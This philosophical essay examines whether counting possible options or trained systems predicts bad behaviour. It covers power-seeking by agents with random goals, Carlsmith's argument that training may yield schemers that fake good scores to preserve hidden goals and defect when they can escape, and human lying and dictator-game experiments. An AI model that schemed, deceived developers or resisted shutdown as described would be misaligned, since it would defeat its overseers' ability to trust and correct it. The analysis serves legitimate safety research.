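Tarsney gives the most careful account of what we can infer from ignorance alone. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has a randomly generated utility function. He assumes only that the distribution of utilities satisfies three conditions: every assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

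Tarsney compares situations by the lotteries they make available, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He gives four definitions of having more power and works out how often a random agent, choosing between two situations, would pick the one that gives it more power.

| The more powerful situation offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that the other offers, and more | More than half the time |
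| A set of lotteries that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Almost certainly |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | At least half the time |
| A set that extends in every direction beyond a relabelled copy of the other's | More than half the time |

These results support some familiar claims about what most agents would want. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it faces only one lottery. If it survived, it could presumably get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it would have others as well. Survival therefore usually gives more power by the definition in the top row. Information is similar, because an agent that learns something without giving anything up can still act as though it hadn't learned it.

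Tarsney admits that these comparisons involve some idealisation. The one about survival assumes that the agent does not care whether it is dead or idle, but Thorstad's agent that wants to shut down does care.

Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither option offers everything the other does. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two abilities. One lets an agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the others equally likely. The other lets it make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

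Suppose that there are ten outcomes, and that an easily pleased agent values nine of them at 1 and the worst at 0. Ruling out the worst outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while tripling the chance of a good one gives it only 11/12. A hard-to-please agent instead values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. Ruling out one of those nine gives it an expected utility of 1/9, while tripling the chance of the best outcome gives it 1/4. Both agents are compatible with Tarsney's three conditions, so we can't say which ability a random agent would prefer until we know how its utilities tend to be spread.

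The results are more informative about an agent that could get almost absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximise expected utility would be tempted to seek such power, unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it had very serious drawbacks. He thinks we may learn relatively little from the results about a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

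Some agents might dislike seeking power for its own sake, as many decent people do. Tarsney accepts that we then can't be certain an agent will take any particular action, since it could have an arbitrarily strong aversion to that action. He suggests that this might not change which option is more likely, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent's basic preferences should think it as likely to be drawn to power as averse to it. He leaves a full treatment for another paper. His suggestion is sound when we know nothing about the agent's preferences, but it stops applying once we have reason to think the agent is moral, because a moral agent is averse to many ways of getting power, though it may not be averse to power itself.

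Tarsney does not claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be random or close to random. Their values may predictably make them uninterested in power, or make any power they gain harmless. He is also unsure how hard it will be to train away unwanted tendencies. But he thinks the exact probabilities hardly matter when deciding whether to worry about catastrophe, since even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

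### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow starts from the same ignorance and finds much weaker tendencies. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. He assumes that the value we expect Sia to place on a possible world is the same for every world, that the actual value is as likely to fall a given distance above that expectation as below it, and that how much Sia values one world is independent of how much it values another. A world here is a complete way for things to turn out, including what Sia chooses, so Sia can care about how it gets a result as well as about the result.

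On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With more than two options, some can still be more likely than others to be its favourite. If Sia's values for different worlds follow the same normal distribution, it is more likely to choose options whose consequences are more predictable. The expected utility of an unpredictable option is an average over many worlds, so it tends to be middling, whereas that of a predictable option is more often very high or very low.

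Gallow's illustration has three options, which Sia chooses with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He calls one of n options favoured if its probability exceeds 1/n, which is 33.3 per cent here. A favoured option can still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Gallow also proves that Sia chooses each of n options with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25 per cent for three options and 12.5 per cent for four.

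He finds two other tendencies. First, Sia tends to keep its current desires. Suppose it can either keep them and later choose between two prizes, or change them and be sure of choosing the first prize. If its values for the three possible results are independent and have the same distribution, each result is equally likely to be the one it values most. Two of the three involve keeping its desires, so it keeps them with probability 2/3. Second, Sia tends to choose actions that may allow more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of many later prizes, it will probably wait.

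An action can allow more choices later without being safe. Gallow imagines that Sia can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of Sia's possible plans begin with a round of roulette, because the safe option leads to no further choices. If Sia commits to a plan at the start and the plans are otherwise alike, it is much more likely to play than to stop. Sia may also have more choices if humans are around to react to what it does. Gallow concludes that these tendencies support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best, since each can make Sia either more or less likely to kill humans.

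Gallow's result does not mean that an agent with random desires would probably behave well. Suppose Sia stands at the kerb with one way of helping and three crimes to choose from, all equally predictable. Sia chooses each with probability 1/4, so no particular crime is more likely than helping, but the probability of committing some crime is 75 per cent, the same as the share of immoral options. Gallow's argument weakens the case for expecting random agents to seek resources or power in particular, but anyone who really thinks that an agent's desires are random can still argue from the number of immoral options.

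The main objection to Gallow's argument concerns sequences of actions. In the discussion of his draft, a commenter proposed an environment with a million time steps, in which an agent makes small changes to a thousand numbers that describe the world. The agent can also spend its first step improving its technology, which makes every later change ten times as large. Gallow's theorem implies that random desires are equally likely to favour one particular sequence of a million small changes or one that begins by improving technology and continues with particular large changes. But nearly all of the sequences that are best for some agent could still begin with improving technology, because doing so makes far more results reachable.

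Both claims can be true. With ten prizes, Sia is equally likely to prefer the first to the seventh or the seventh to the first. If it values them independently, it still waits on the first day 90 per cent of the time, because nine of the ten prizes come later. Knowing that an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans isn't enough to work out how likely it is to take a particular first step.

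Gallow agreed that more plans may begin with an action that allows more choices, which makes that action more likely. But he said that such plans may also be less predictable, which makes them less likely, and that he had no idea which effect would be larger in the commenter's environment. The objection shows that comparing plans two at a time can't rule out a tendency to gain technology or resources. It doesn't show that real agents have this tendency, because the commenter chose an environment in which improving technology takes one step in a million and has no other drawback.

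Another commenter in the same discussion rejected the idea of a randomly selected goal altogether. This commenter would accept only the distribution of goals that actual training produces, and thought it far from obvious that this distribution favours harmful goals.

### When the values are known to be moral

Suppose we learn only that the agent at the kerb ranks every crime below every permissible option. Its permissible options are to help the old lady, to help her and carry her shopping, or to walk past. We should now count only the rearrangements that are consistent with what we know. There are six ways to order the three permissible options, and none of them puts a crime on top. This would still be true if we listed 9,999 crimes instead of three.

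The theorems can still apply to such an agent's permissible choices. If we don't know what a decent person wants to do with her life, we can reasonably expect her to prefer a job that leaves several careers open over an otherwise similar job that leads to only one of them. Similarly, an AI with good values might prefer to keep running when its values permit it, because it could then do more of what it cares about. To predict whether it would resist a legitimate order to shut down, we would need to know whether its values permit resistance. If they forbid it, accepting shutdown is the only option left to count, however many futures the AI could reach by refusing.

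## Arguments that count possible trained systems: scheming

We usually learn what people value by watching what they do, but this works less well for an AI system that behaves well only to get through its training. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a system a "schemer" if it understands how its developers train it and aims for a high score so that it, or other AIs, will have more power later. He thinks that most arguments for expecting schemers rely on counting possible systems.

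Suppose that developers reward a system for every gold coin it collects during an episode, the stretch of activity that they score at one time. Four kinds of system would do well:

- A system that wants gold coins in each episode, which is exactly what the developers reward.
- A system that wants something that nearly always comes with them, such as round gold things.
- A system that wants the reward itself.
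- A schemer, which wants something beyond the episode, such as the most paperclips over all time. It collects coins because it expects a good score to keep training from changing its goal.

The counting argument then runs:

- Systems that don't scheme need fairly specific goals to score well.
- A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since paperclips, staples and happiness would all give it a reason to score well.
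- So, of the possible systems that score well, more are schemers than not.
- So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

A cruder argument is that training will probably produce a bad goal because most possible goals are bad. Carlsmith compares this to arguing that nobody will ever build a car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Training doesn't produce goals at random, just as engineers don't arrange parts at random. The argument about schemers partly accounts for this, because its claim is only that most systems that score well are schemers.

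The counting argument also assumes that a system can preserve its goal by scheming, which Carlsmith doubts. Training might keep changing the goal no matter how well the system scores. A schemer trained to collect coins would collect them equally well whether it wanted paperclips or staples, so its score would not stop its goal from drifting from one to the other. A system that foresaw this would have less to gain from scheming.

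### Options and trained systems compared

| | Counting an agent's options | Counting trained systems |
|---|---|---|
| Each item in the count | An action that one agent could take | A system that would score well in training |
| What picks an item | The agent, when it decides | The training process, before the finished system decides anything |
| Where the weights come from | The agent's values | The score, and any other tendency of training to produce some systems more than others |
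| When the share equals the probability | Immoral and moral options have the same average weight | Schemers and other systems have the same average weight |

The odds formula for options therefore also works for trained systems, but its terms stand for different things. Adding crimes to Thorstad's list at the kerb doesn't increase the number of schemers among the possible systems that would score well at collecting coins, and a schemer might choose the only wrong option out of a thousand.

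### The strict argument and the hazy one

Carlsmith calls the argument above the strict counting argument, and he doesn't rely on it. It needs the premise that training is about equally likely to produce any high-scoring system. But schemers differ as a class from other systems, and training might favour or penalise the whole class.

Carlsmith gives the example of a man called Bob who has gone out to eat in a town with ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai. If we treat all the restaurants as equally likely, the probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 83 per cent. If we treat the cuisines as equally likely, it is 33 per cent. But if Bob loves Mexican food, he probably went to the Mexican restaurant. Carlsmith doesn't think the number of restaurants is wholly irrelevant, because a cuisine with more restaurants is more likely to include an excellent one.

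A looser version, which Carlsmith calls the hazy counting argument, persuades him more. He argues that there are many ways a system could become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong account of why training won't produce one. The number of goals still matters here. Carlsmith wouldn't give similar weight to the possibility that a system aims for high scores so that the staff who built it get pay rises, because only one peculiar goal leads to it. He admits that the hazy argument is "unprincipled and informal".

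Overall, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a somewhat better-than-human system that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and was trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. He reached that figure by judgement, not by counting. Someone else could accept the hazy argument and choose 10 per cent or 50, because the argument supports nothing more precise than "substantial".

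### A parody about memorising

In 2024, two critics answered with a parody that has the same form:

- A neural network needs to compute a fairly specific function to get new cases right.
- A network that merely memorises its training data can do almost anything on new cases.
- So, of the possible networks that fit the training data, more are memorisers than not.
- So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a memoriser.

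Critics parody the counting argument by applying it to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of ways to answer all 100 million such sums while getting those examples right has more than 430 million digits, and almost every one of those ways gets nearly all the other sums wrong. The argument therefore implies that the network should fail on new sums, but networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen. It also implies that larger networks should do worse on new cases, because they can represent more ways of going wrong, but they usually do better. The critics conclude that counts of this kind are no evidence, and they put the chance that future AI systems will start to scheme spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

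Carlsmith first used the restaurant example to urge caution about counting, and later extended it to answer the parody. Suppose that last week Bob could choose between a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. He played golf, so anyone who had predicted a cinema by counting the options was wrong. This week he eats out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican and one Indian. His choice of golf tells us very little about what he likes to eat, so it would be odd to become confident that he avoided Chinese food. In the same way, Carlsmith thinks it would have been reasonable to worry about memorising before anyone had seen how networks behave. Researchers did worry, because they commonly assumed that a model with more parameters than data points would fail on new data.

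This reply defends the hazy argument better than the strict one. Someone who gave memorising a 50 per cent chance made an ordinary mistake and needn't change their methods much. But anyone who reasoned from the number with 430 million digits was almost certain of memorising, so they have to give up that way of counting.

It would be different if training avoided memorisers and schemers for the same reason. But a schemer, unlike a memoriser, goes on collecting coins in new episodes as long as it thinks a good score serves its purposes. The critics do suggest a reason. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when a subtle sign tells it that it could escape. This is the right kind of evidence, but it's hard to know how much weight to give it, because an honest system that refuses a request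 over one suspicious detail also changes its behaviour sharply.

The critics also deny that training inserts a goal into an otherwise finished system. They think that a network learns many habits for particular situations, and that a goal is our summary of how it behaves. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many surgical plans with a language model and picks the one that another network rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Given enough plans, it would pick freak ones that the second network rates wrongly, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers. If goals are like this, training doesn't select one from a list such as paperclips, staples and happiness.

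Carlsmith agrees that a system's goals may be hard to separate from its habits, and thinks this could make it harder for training to produce a schemer. But people's goals are also hard to separate from their habits, and people still buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there. An AI system that can plan a journey like that seems to have enough of a goal for scheming.

### Counting programs instead of behaviours

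Other defenders say that the parody counts functions, meaning complete sets of answers, when it should count the programs or parameter settings that produce them. (Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts.) Many settings can produce the same set of answers, and some sets come from far more settings than others.

Counting programs can give a very different result from counting the sets of answers they produce. In a toy case, each program is eleven bits long and answers ten new yes-or-no questions. If the first bit is 0, the program applies the correct rule and ignores the other ten bits. If the first bit is 1, the other ten bits are its answers. Only one of the 1,024 possible sets of answers is entirely correct, or about 0.1 per cent. But just over half of the programs, 1,025 of 2,048, give that set of answers.

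People who hold this view say that the argument for schemers survives the change, because the part of a schemer that specifies its goal can contain anything. Whether the argument survives depends on what else a schemer needs. Suppose that ten bits specify a goal, and that one pattern makes a program honest while the other 1,023 give it some unrelated long-term goal. Suppose a schemer also needs 15 further bits set exactly right to work out why it should play along and when to stop. If those 15 bits can take any values in an honest program, there are 32,768 honest programs and 1,023 schemers, so honest programs outnumber schemers by about 32 to one.

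A defender can object that any highly capable system has to make long-term plans, so an honest one needs most of the same machinery as a schemer. If it needs 12 of the 15 bits, three are left free. That gives eight honest programs and 1,023 schemers, or about 128 schemers for each honest program. I made these figures up, but nobody has real ones. The critics are right that counting parameter settings requires much more knowledge than listing goals does.

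### Networks drawn at random

In the case of memorising, researchers can test such a count directly by comparing trained networks with networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data. They train the first group by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Its usual form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small batch of examples at each step.

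*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) trained a network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell whether each digit was odd or even, then tested it on 100 new images. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, and the network could produce any of them while fitting the training data. More than half of these get between 47 and 53 images wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong.

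They trained the network a million times and compared the results with a million random draws. The trained networks got 1.88 per cent of the new images wrong on average, and the random ones 1.61 per cent. The same few dozen labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the results under both methods. The two methods also agreed when tested with other optimisers, other kinds of network, and data on clothing, film reviews and radar signals from the ionosphere. This fits the finding of *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) that SGD-like methods reach particular logical functions about as often as random sampling does.

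So a count of labellings predicts that the network will do no better than chance, while a count weighted by parameter settings predicts roughly what training produces. One weakness is that Mingard and colleagues used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, because drawing networks until some fitted all 10,000 images would take far too long.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, avoided the approximation by using very small training sets. They drew parameters at random until a network classified every training example correctly, a method called guess-and-check. They also showed that bad solutions exist by training small networks to fit 11 examples and fail on five others. Yet they found that guess-and-check and other methods without gradients did about as well on new data as SGD. They proposed what researchers now call the volume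 hypothesis: among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that do well on new data take up much more volume than those that do badly.

Later results were mixed. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) found that guess-and-check networks did worse on new data than networks trained by SGD, in experiments with two classes and at most 32 training examples. It attributes the earlier result to how Chiang's group had set the starting parameters and scaled the errors. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proved, for a simplified kind of network, that guess-and-check does worse on new data as networks get wider, but better as they get deeper. A 2026 study by Yang and others used methods from molecular physics on larger data sets and found that typical well-fitting networks often did at least as well as those trained by SGD.

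Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that these studies had used very different amounts of data. They tested networks with 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, each either +1 or −1, on images of digits and clothing in ten classes. To estimate how many parameter settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy, they ran a random walk through the settings and made it less likely to return to combinations it had often visited, so that it reached rare combinations that picking settings at random would almost never find. They did this with 30, 300 and 600 training images, and SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the number of images grew.

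The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that counting always fails for neural networks. Counting parameter settings comes close to predicting how trained networks generalise when there is plenty of data, but with little data, training also favours some solutions in ways that counting doesn't predict. These results are hard to extend to scheming, because none of these networks could scheme and nobody has measured how much of the parameter space schemers occupy in a network that could. Pakman and colleagues also observe that how well a network generalises depends on which new cases it is tested on. In these experiments, the test images came from the same source as the training images. A schemer could do perfectly on tests like those and still betray its developers when it got the chance. If schemers and honest systems give the same answers throughout training, even an enormous training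 set may contain almost no data on which of the two training has produced.

### What training can tell apart

Selection in training could offset even a huge numerical advantage for schemers. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel this advantage. He understands that training a very large network may take more than a million. If each step instead lowered the odds of a schemer by only 0.1 per cent, about 69,000 steps would still bring them from 2¹⁰⁰ to one down to even.

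Training of any length helps only if it selects against schemers, so the most important question is whether schemers score lower than, higher than or the same as non-schemers.

Schemers may score lower because they have more to think about. A schemer has to work out that it should play along, and keep checking whether it is time to stop. Carlsmith imagines a network that can take just under 10,000 steps of reasoning in a row for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten of them, scheming uses about 0.1 per cent of the network's reasoning steps. But a schemer might also save some parameters by having a simpler goal than honesty. Carlsmith estimates that a network with a trillion parameters needs at most a million of them to represent a concept like honesty, so the saving is at most 0.0001 per cent. Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty in order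 to fake it. He calls this a toy calculation, and the two percentages are not directly comparable, because nobody knows how many parameters a step of reasoning is worth.

Developers could make scheming harder by giving systems less time, making them reason in notes that people can read, or setting up fake opportunities to escape. If a system develops a long-term goal before it understands that it is in training, it has no reason to hide that goal. It will sometimes give up reward to pursue the goal, and training will tend to correct this.

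Schemers may score higher when developers reward the wrong thing. Suppose graders sometimes mark down a true answer because it's unwelcome. A system that only wants to tell the truth loses marks, while a schemer tells the graders what they like to hear. A system that simply wants the reward does the same, so bad grading selects against honesty without selecting for schemers in particular. Carlsmith worries that turning such a system into a schemer may still be the easiest way for training to raise its score, because schemer-like goals are so common that one may always be close to the system's current goals. But gradient descent works by small changes that each have to improve the score, and a partial change toward scheming may not improve it.

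If both kinds of system score the same, something other than the score must determine which one training produces. Carlsmith compares training to a buyer who is determined to get the cheapest house but also has tastes we don't understand. We should usually predict the buyer's choice from the price, but if two houses cost the same, the choice depends only on those tastes. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives a version of the volume hypothesis in which, apart from the errors a network makes, the outcome depends mainly on how much of the parameter space surrounds each kind of network. The count of parameter settings would then matter a great deal. Which kind of system came first might also matter, because training has nothing to correct in a schemer that already scores as well as possible.

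The same problem affects any test that schemers know how to pass. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a system is scheming, and an honest system would certainly pass the test. A pass should leave that estimate at 25 per cent if every schemer would pass too, but lower it to about 14 per cent if the test catches half of all schemers.

### Systems with moral values

If we find out, perhaps by examining its internal workings, that a finished system has moral values and acts on them, then the number of schemers training could have produced is irrelevant to its next choice, just as the ways Thorstad could have been raised are irrelevant to what he does at the kerb.

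A system with good values could still scheme. Happiness over all time is one of the goals on Carlsmith's list, so a schemer can be benevolent. A system that cares about patients might believe that the next round of training would make it indifferent to them, and hide its concern until the training was over. Whether a moral system would do this depends on whether its values allow it to deceive its developers for a good cause. If they don't, it will be open with its developers even when it expects them to make a mistake.

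If the developers then train the system further, the count of possible systems becomes relevant again, this time to what the system may become. Its relevance depends on how far the new training can move the system from its current values. Brief training on tax law probably wouldn't change those values, but a year of rewards for closing sales by any means might.

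## Experiments with people who could do wrong

In some experiments we know how many wrong options each person has, so we can compare the share of immoral options with what people choose. The comparison works best when nobody can split or merge the options at will, as in tasks where people report a number.

### Lying about a number

Suppose that Anna draws a number from one to ten, reports it and receives that many euros. Whatever she draws, one report is true and nine are false, so if lying for money is wrong, 90 per cent of her options are immoral. If every report were equally likely, we would expect her to lie nine times in ten. Across all draws, half of her lies would earn her less than the truth would, because a false number is as likely to be below the true one as above it. When she drew a number under ten, only one in nine of her lies would claim ten.

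In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018), people drew a number at random, could report any number, and earned an amount that depended only on the report. In one version, the experimenter could check what each person had drawn and so tell who had lied and by how much. Most people in that version told the truth. Those who lied claimed the highest number more often than any other, though some claimed a lower one.

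If one person in four lies, the odds of a lie are 1/3, so by the odds formula the average false report has 1/27 of the weight of the true one. This average is misleading because the weight is concentrated on a few high numbers, and a lie that loses money has almost none. Letting Anna also report zero or minus five would add ways to lie without giving her any more reason to do so.

Gneezy and colleagues also found that more people lied partially, claiming more than they had drawn but less than the maximum, when the experimenter could not see the draw. Partial lying was also more common when the highest number was less likely to come up. A liar who worries about looking dishonest has a reason to claim an eight or nine instead of a rare ten. Making the ten rarer changes which false report people choose, even though the number of possible false reports stays the same.

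Many other studies leave the draw private. Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) had people roll a die alone and paid them according to the roll they reported. Nobody could catch an individual liar, so people had less reason to behave well for an observer. But researchers see only the overall pattern of reports, which can look the same whether people are honest or not. An honest group reports each face about a sixth of the time, and so does a group that ignores the die and names faces at random, although about five sixths of its reports are false.

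Participants in this study did not report all the faces of the die equally often. Fischbacher and Heusi estimated that 39 per cent of inexperienced participants were fully honest and about 20 per cent lied as much as they could. Many of the rest lied without claiming the best roll. One can estimate honesty from such data by assuming that nobody lies to earn less. Everyone who reports the worst-paying face is then an honest person who rolled it. About one roll in six lands on that face, so there should be about six honest people for each person who reports it, and 39 per cent honesty corresponds to 6.5 per cent of people reporting it.

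But someone who names faces at random also reports the worst one a sixth of the time. If all of the supposedly honest 39 per cent had done this, their false reports alone would have made up about a third of all the reports in the study. It's hard to believe that so many people would lie with no regard for the money. The die rolls can't rule this out, though, so the grounds for rejecting it are experiments in which someone knew the true number and what we know about people generally.

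Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined data from 90 experiments on private reports in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019). They concluded that people lie surprisingly little and give up about three quarters of what they could gain by lying. This figure has the same ambiguity, because people who reported at random would on average give up all of it. Their further experiments suggested that people tell the truth mainly because they want to be honest and want to look honest. Wanting to look honest would also explain why some liars don't claim the maximum.

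In the observed version of the task, people who know that an experimenter can check the draw may be more honest than usual. But the possibility of a check wouldn't make someone who lies at random prefer profitable lies to costly ones, so it can't explain why liars mostly claimed high payoffs. In both versions, the sums were small and the victim was an experimenter with a research budget, so the results are weak evidence of how often people would lie for a fortune or to someone the lie would hurt.

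The tasks also can't show what happens when people misjudge options one at a time, because Anna knows which of her ten reports is true. Her task tests whether temptation grows with the number of lies she could tell, not whether people who face many difficult moral judgements get more of them wrong.

### Adding the option to take

Experimenters can also compare people who have an immoral option with people who don't. In the dictator game, one person (the "dictator") receives money and decides how much to pass to a stranger, who has no say. Dictators usually pass on something, and economists had treated this as evidence that people care about fairness or the welfare of others. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) tested what happens when dictators can take money as well as give it.

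The players were students at the University of Maryland. Both players started with $5, and the dictator got another $5. In the basic version, dictators could give the other player anything from nothing to $5 in steps of 50 cents, for a total of 11 options. A second version added one option, taking $1 from the other player. In a third, dictators could take up to $5. The fourth kept the third version's options, but both players first earned their money by sorting and handling charity mail for half an hour.

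The table compares the results with what we would see if dictators chose amounts at random. This comparison assumes that the amounts they could take, up to $5, also went in steps of 50 cents.

| Version | Dictators | Options that take money | Giving, if choices were random | Giving, as observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 0 of 11 | 91% | 71% |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 1 of 12 | 83% | 35% |
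| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10 of 21 | 48% | 10% |
| The same, with earned money | 47 | 10 of 21 | 48% | 6% |

If dictators chose at random, giving would fall as taking options were added. But the one extra option in the second version should then have reduced giving by about 8 percentage points, and giving fell by 36. In the third version, the median dictator took $4.50, so at least half took that much or more. Only about a tenth would have done so by choosing at random. Counting options would have predicted roughly how many people took something, but greatly underestimated how much they took.

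The last two rows are harder to explain by the number of immoral options, because the options are the same in both. Only 13 of the 47 dictators took anything when both sides had worked for their money, compared with at least half when they hadn't. About two thirds of those who had worked neither gave nor took. List suggests that people think worse of taking what someone has earned than of taking what an experimenter has just handed out.

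A model with fixed weights, like Luce's, also has trouble explaining the second version. Under his rule, a new option reduces the probability of each old one by the same proportion, so for giving to fall from 71 to 35 per cent, about half of the dictators would have had to take the dollar. List's averages imply that far fewer did. The 46 dictators gave a net total of about $15, and the 16 givers must have given between $25 and $30, depending on how one reads his figure for the average gift, so roughly 10 to 15 people took $1, or between a fifth and a third of the group. Some people who would have given in the basic version apparently neither gave nor took once taking was possible.

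List suggests that the option to take changes what giving nothing means. When dictators can only give, keeping everything is the most selfish thing they can do with money they have just been handed, and the experimenter seems to be inviting them to share it. When they can also take from the other player, someone who gives nothing has passed up a more selfish choice. List calls this interpretation speculative because his experiment could not identify the mechanism. Dictators might instead read permission to take as a sign that all the money is rightfully theirs.

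Nicholas Bardsley had already found that people give less when they are allowed to take. In the version closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. Alexander Cappelen and others later repeated List's comparison and found that the proportion of givers fell from 74 to 34 per cent.

*Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (Abraham and Krčál, 2026) looked more directly at expectations. Its experiment involved 288 students in the Czech city of Brno, half of them dictators. Each dictator started with 375 units (€15) and each recipient with 125 (€5). Some dictators could give up to 200 units in steps of 25, and others could also take 25, 50 or 75. In the versions most like the usual game, giving fell from 64 to 42 per cent when taking was possible, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

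They also asked dictators to guess how much the recipients expected to get from them. The average guess was 25 units when dictators could only give and −17 when they could also take, so dictators who could take thought, on average, that recipients expected to lose money. This fits List's account better than the idea that the number of immoral options predicts choices, because having more options doesn't by itself explain why expectations would turn negative. It doesn't prove that these beliefs drove the choices, though, since people who have decided to take may tell themselves that the recipient expected it.

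The proportion of dictators who made the most selfish choice available hardly changed. It was 36 per cent when the worst they could do was give nothing, and 32 per cent when they could take 75 units. About a third of these students seem to do whatever pays best, whether that is giving nothing or taking money.

So it matters a great deal whether a selfish person has any profitable wrong option. At least half of Abraham and Krčál's dictators took money when the game allowed taking as well as giving, though only a quarter of their options involved taking. We can't tell from the experiment whether a fourth or fifth way of taking would have made any difference.

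Abraham and Krčál had two further groups, in which recipients decided for themselves whether to enter the game. In these groups, 50 per cent of people gave without the taking options and 43 per cent gave with them. They suggest that when recipients choose to enter, the game is more like asking someone for help, and that people have settled habits for responding to such requests that depend less on the exact options available. If that's right, the same three extra options have a large effect in one setting and a small one in another. But the evidence is weak, because the difference was not significant when they tested directly whether the drop was smaller for voluntary recipients, and they describe their results as preliminary.

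None of these experiments isolates the effect of the number of immoral options. List's dictators who could take up to $5 had more ways of taking than those who could take $1, but they could also gain five times as much. Nearly twice as many people took $5 in the third version as took $1 in the second, as one would expect if taking feels almost equally wrong whatever the amount. To separate the number of options from the size of the gain, an experimenter could give some people one button for taking $1 and others ten buttons that all do the same thing. Models in which copies share one temptation predict that the two groups would behave alike. If the group with ten buttons took money more often, the number of options itself would matter.

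One can also doubt that taking is immoral here. The rules allow it, the money came from the experimenter a few minutes earlier, and dictators may see the experiment as a game. List warns against applying laboratory results elsewhere without a theory of how the situations differ. He uses an old lady crossing the street as an example of an everyday situation that makes people feel responsible for a stranger, and he thinks our behaviour there follows social norms. He doesn't test this, but Thorstad assumes it about himself.

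### Which acts seem possible

At the kerb, robbery wouldn't occur to most people, so they wouldn't compare it with helping. Williams and McDowell treat this as a matter of character, and psychologists have tried to measure something similar in ordinary people.

In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) asked people whether various events were possible. If a man with no money needs to get across town, he can walk or steal a bicycle, but he can't fly there by flapping his arms. People who have time to think generally see this. When participants had to answer quickly, they were more likely to call immoral acts impossible and, to a smaller extent, irrational ones too. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay (Harvard Gazette, 2017).

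Cushman suggests, according to the Harvard Gazette, that people want to be practical when they think about what might happen. Since they shouldn't do immoral or irrational things, it saves time to treat these as impossible and concentrate on the rest.

People might misread the question when they hurry. "You can't do that" often means "you mustn't", so they might say "impossible" when they mean "wrong". Phillips and Cushman found similar results when they asked what a person could do or might do, but those words have some of the same ambiguity. More helpfully, they also looked at judgements about whether somebody was forced to act, which seem to depend on what else the person could have done. These judgements followed the quick answers about possibility more closely than the considered ones. This suggests that the quick answers reflect something people use in their thinking, and not only a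 misreading of one word.

In *The moral landscape of war*, Watkins and Brandt (2019) repeated the experiment as a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they had results. They found the same effect, and found that it differed with how bad the act was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. They also tried stories set in wartime, where killing an enemy soldier may be permissible but killing a civilian is not. If quick judgements of possibility closely followed people's moral views, they should have changed with the setting. The war stories did not affect the answers in the way Watkins and Brandt had expected. Perhaps the quick answers come from general associations with acts like killing, and people apply the exceptions only on reflection.

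*How we know what not to think* (2019) reviews research on how people pick out actions worth considering from everything they could do. Phillips, Morris and Cushman concluded that the actions people consider by default are likely to occur and generally valuable. This is a problem for any model in which a person gives each of 9,999 crimes a rough score and might overrate one of them. People don't have time to score thousands of options, and they can't overrate a crime that never comes to mind. In the odds formula, such a crime has a base probability close to zero.

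There is a large gap between judging and choosing, though. Participants in these studies had nothing to gain and answered for a typical person in a story, so we can't tell from the results what occurs to a thief who sees an open handbag. If people think first of what has generally worked, a person who has often stolen may think of stealing first. The effect also weakens when people have time to think. Someone who needs money badly enough to consider every way of getting it will eventually think of robbery, so the effect offers less protection against a crime planned over several weeks than against one committed on impulse.

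### Crime outside the laboratory

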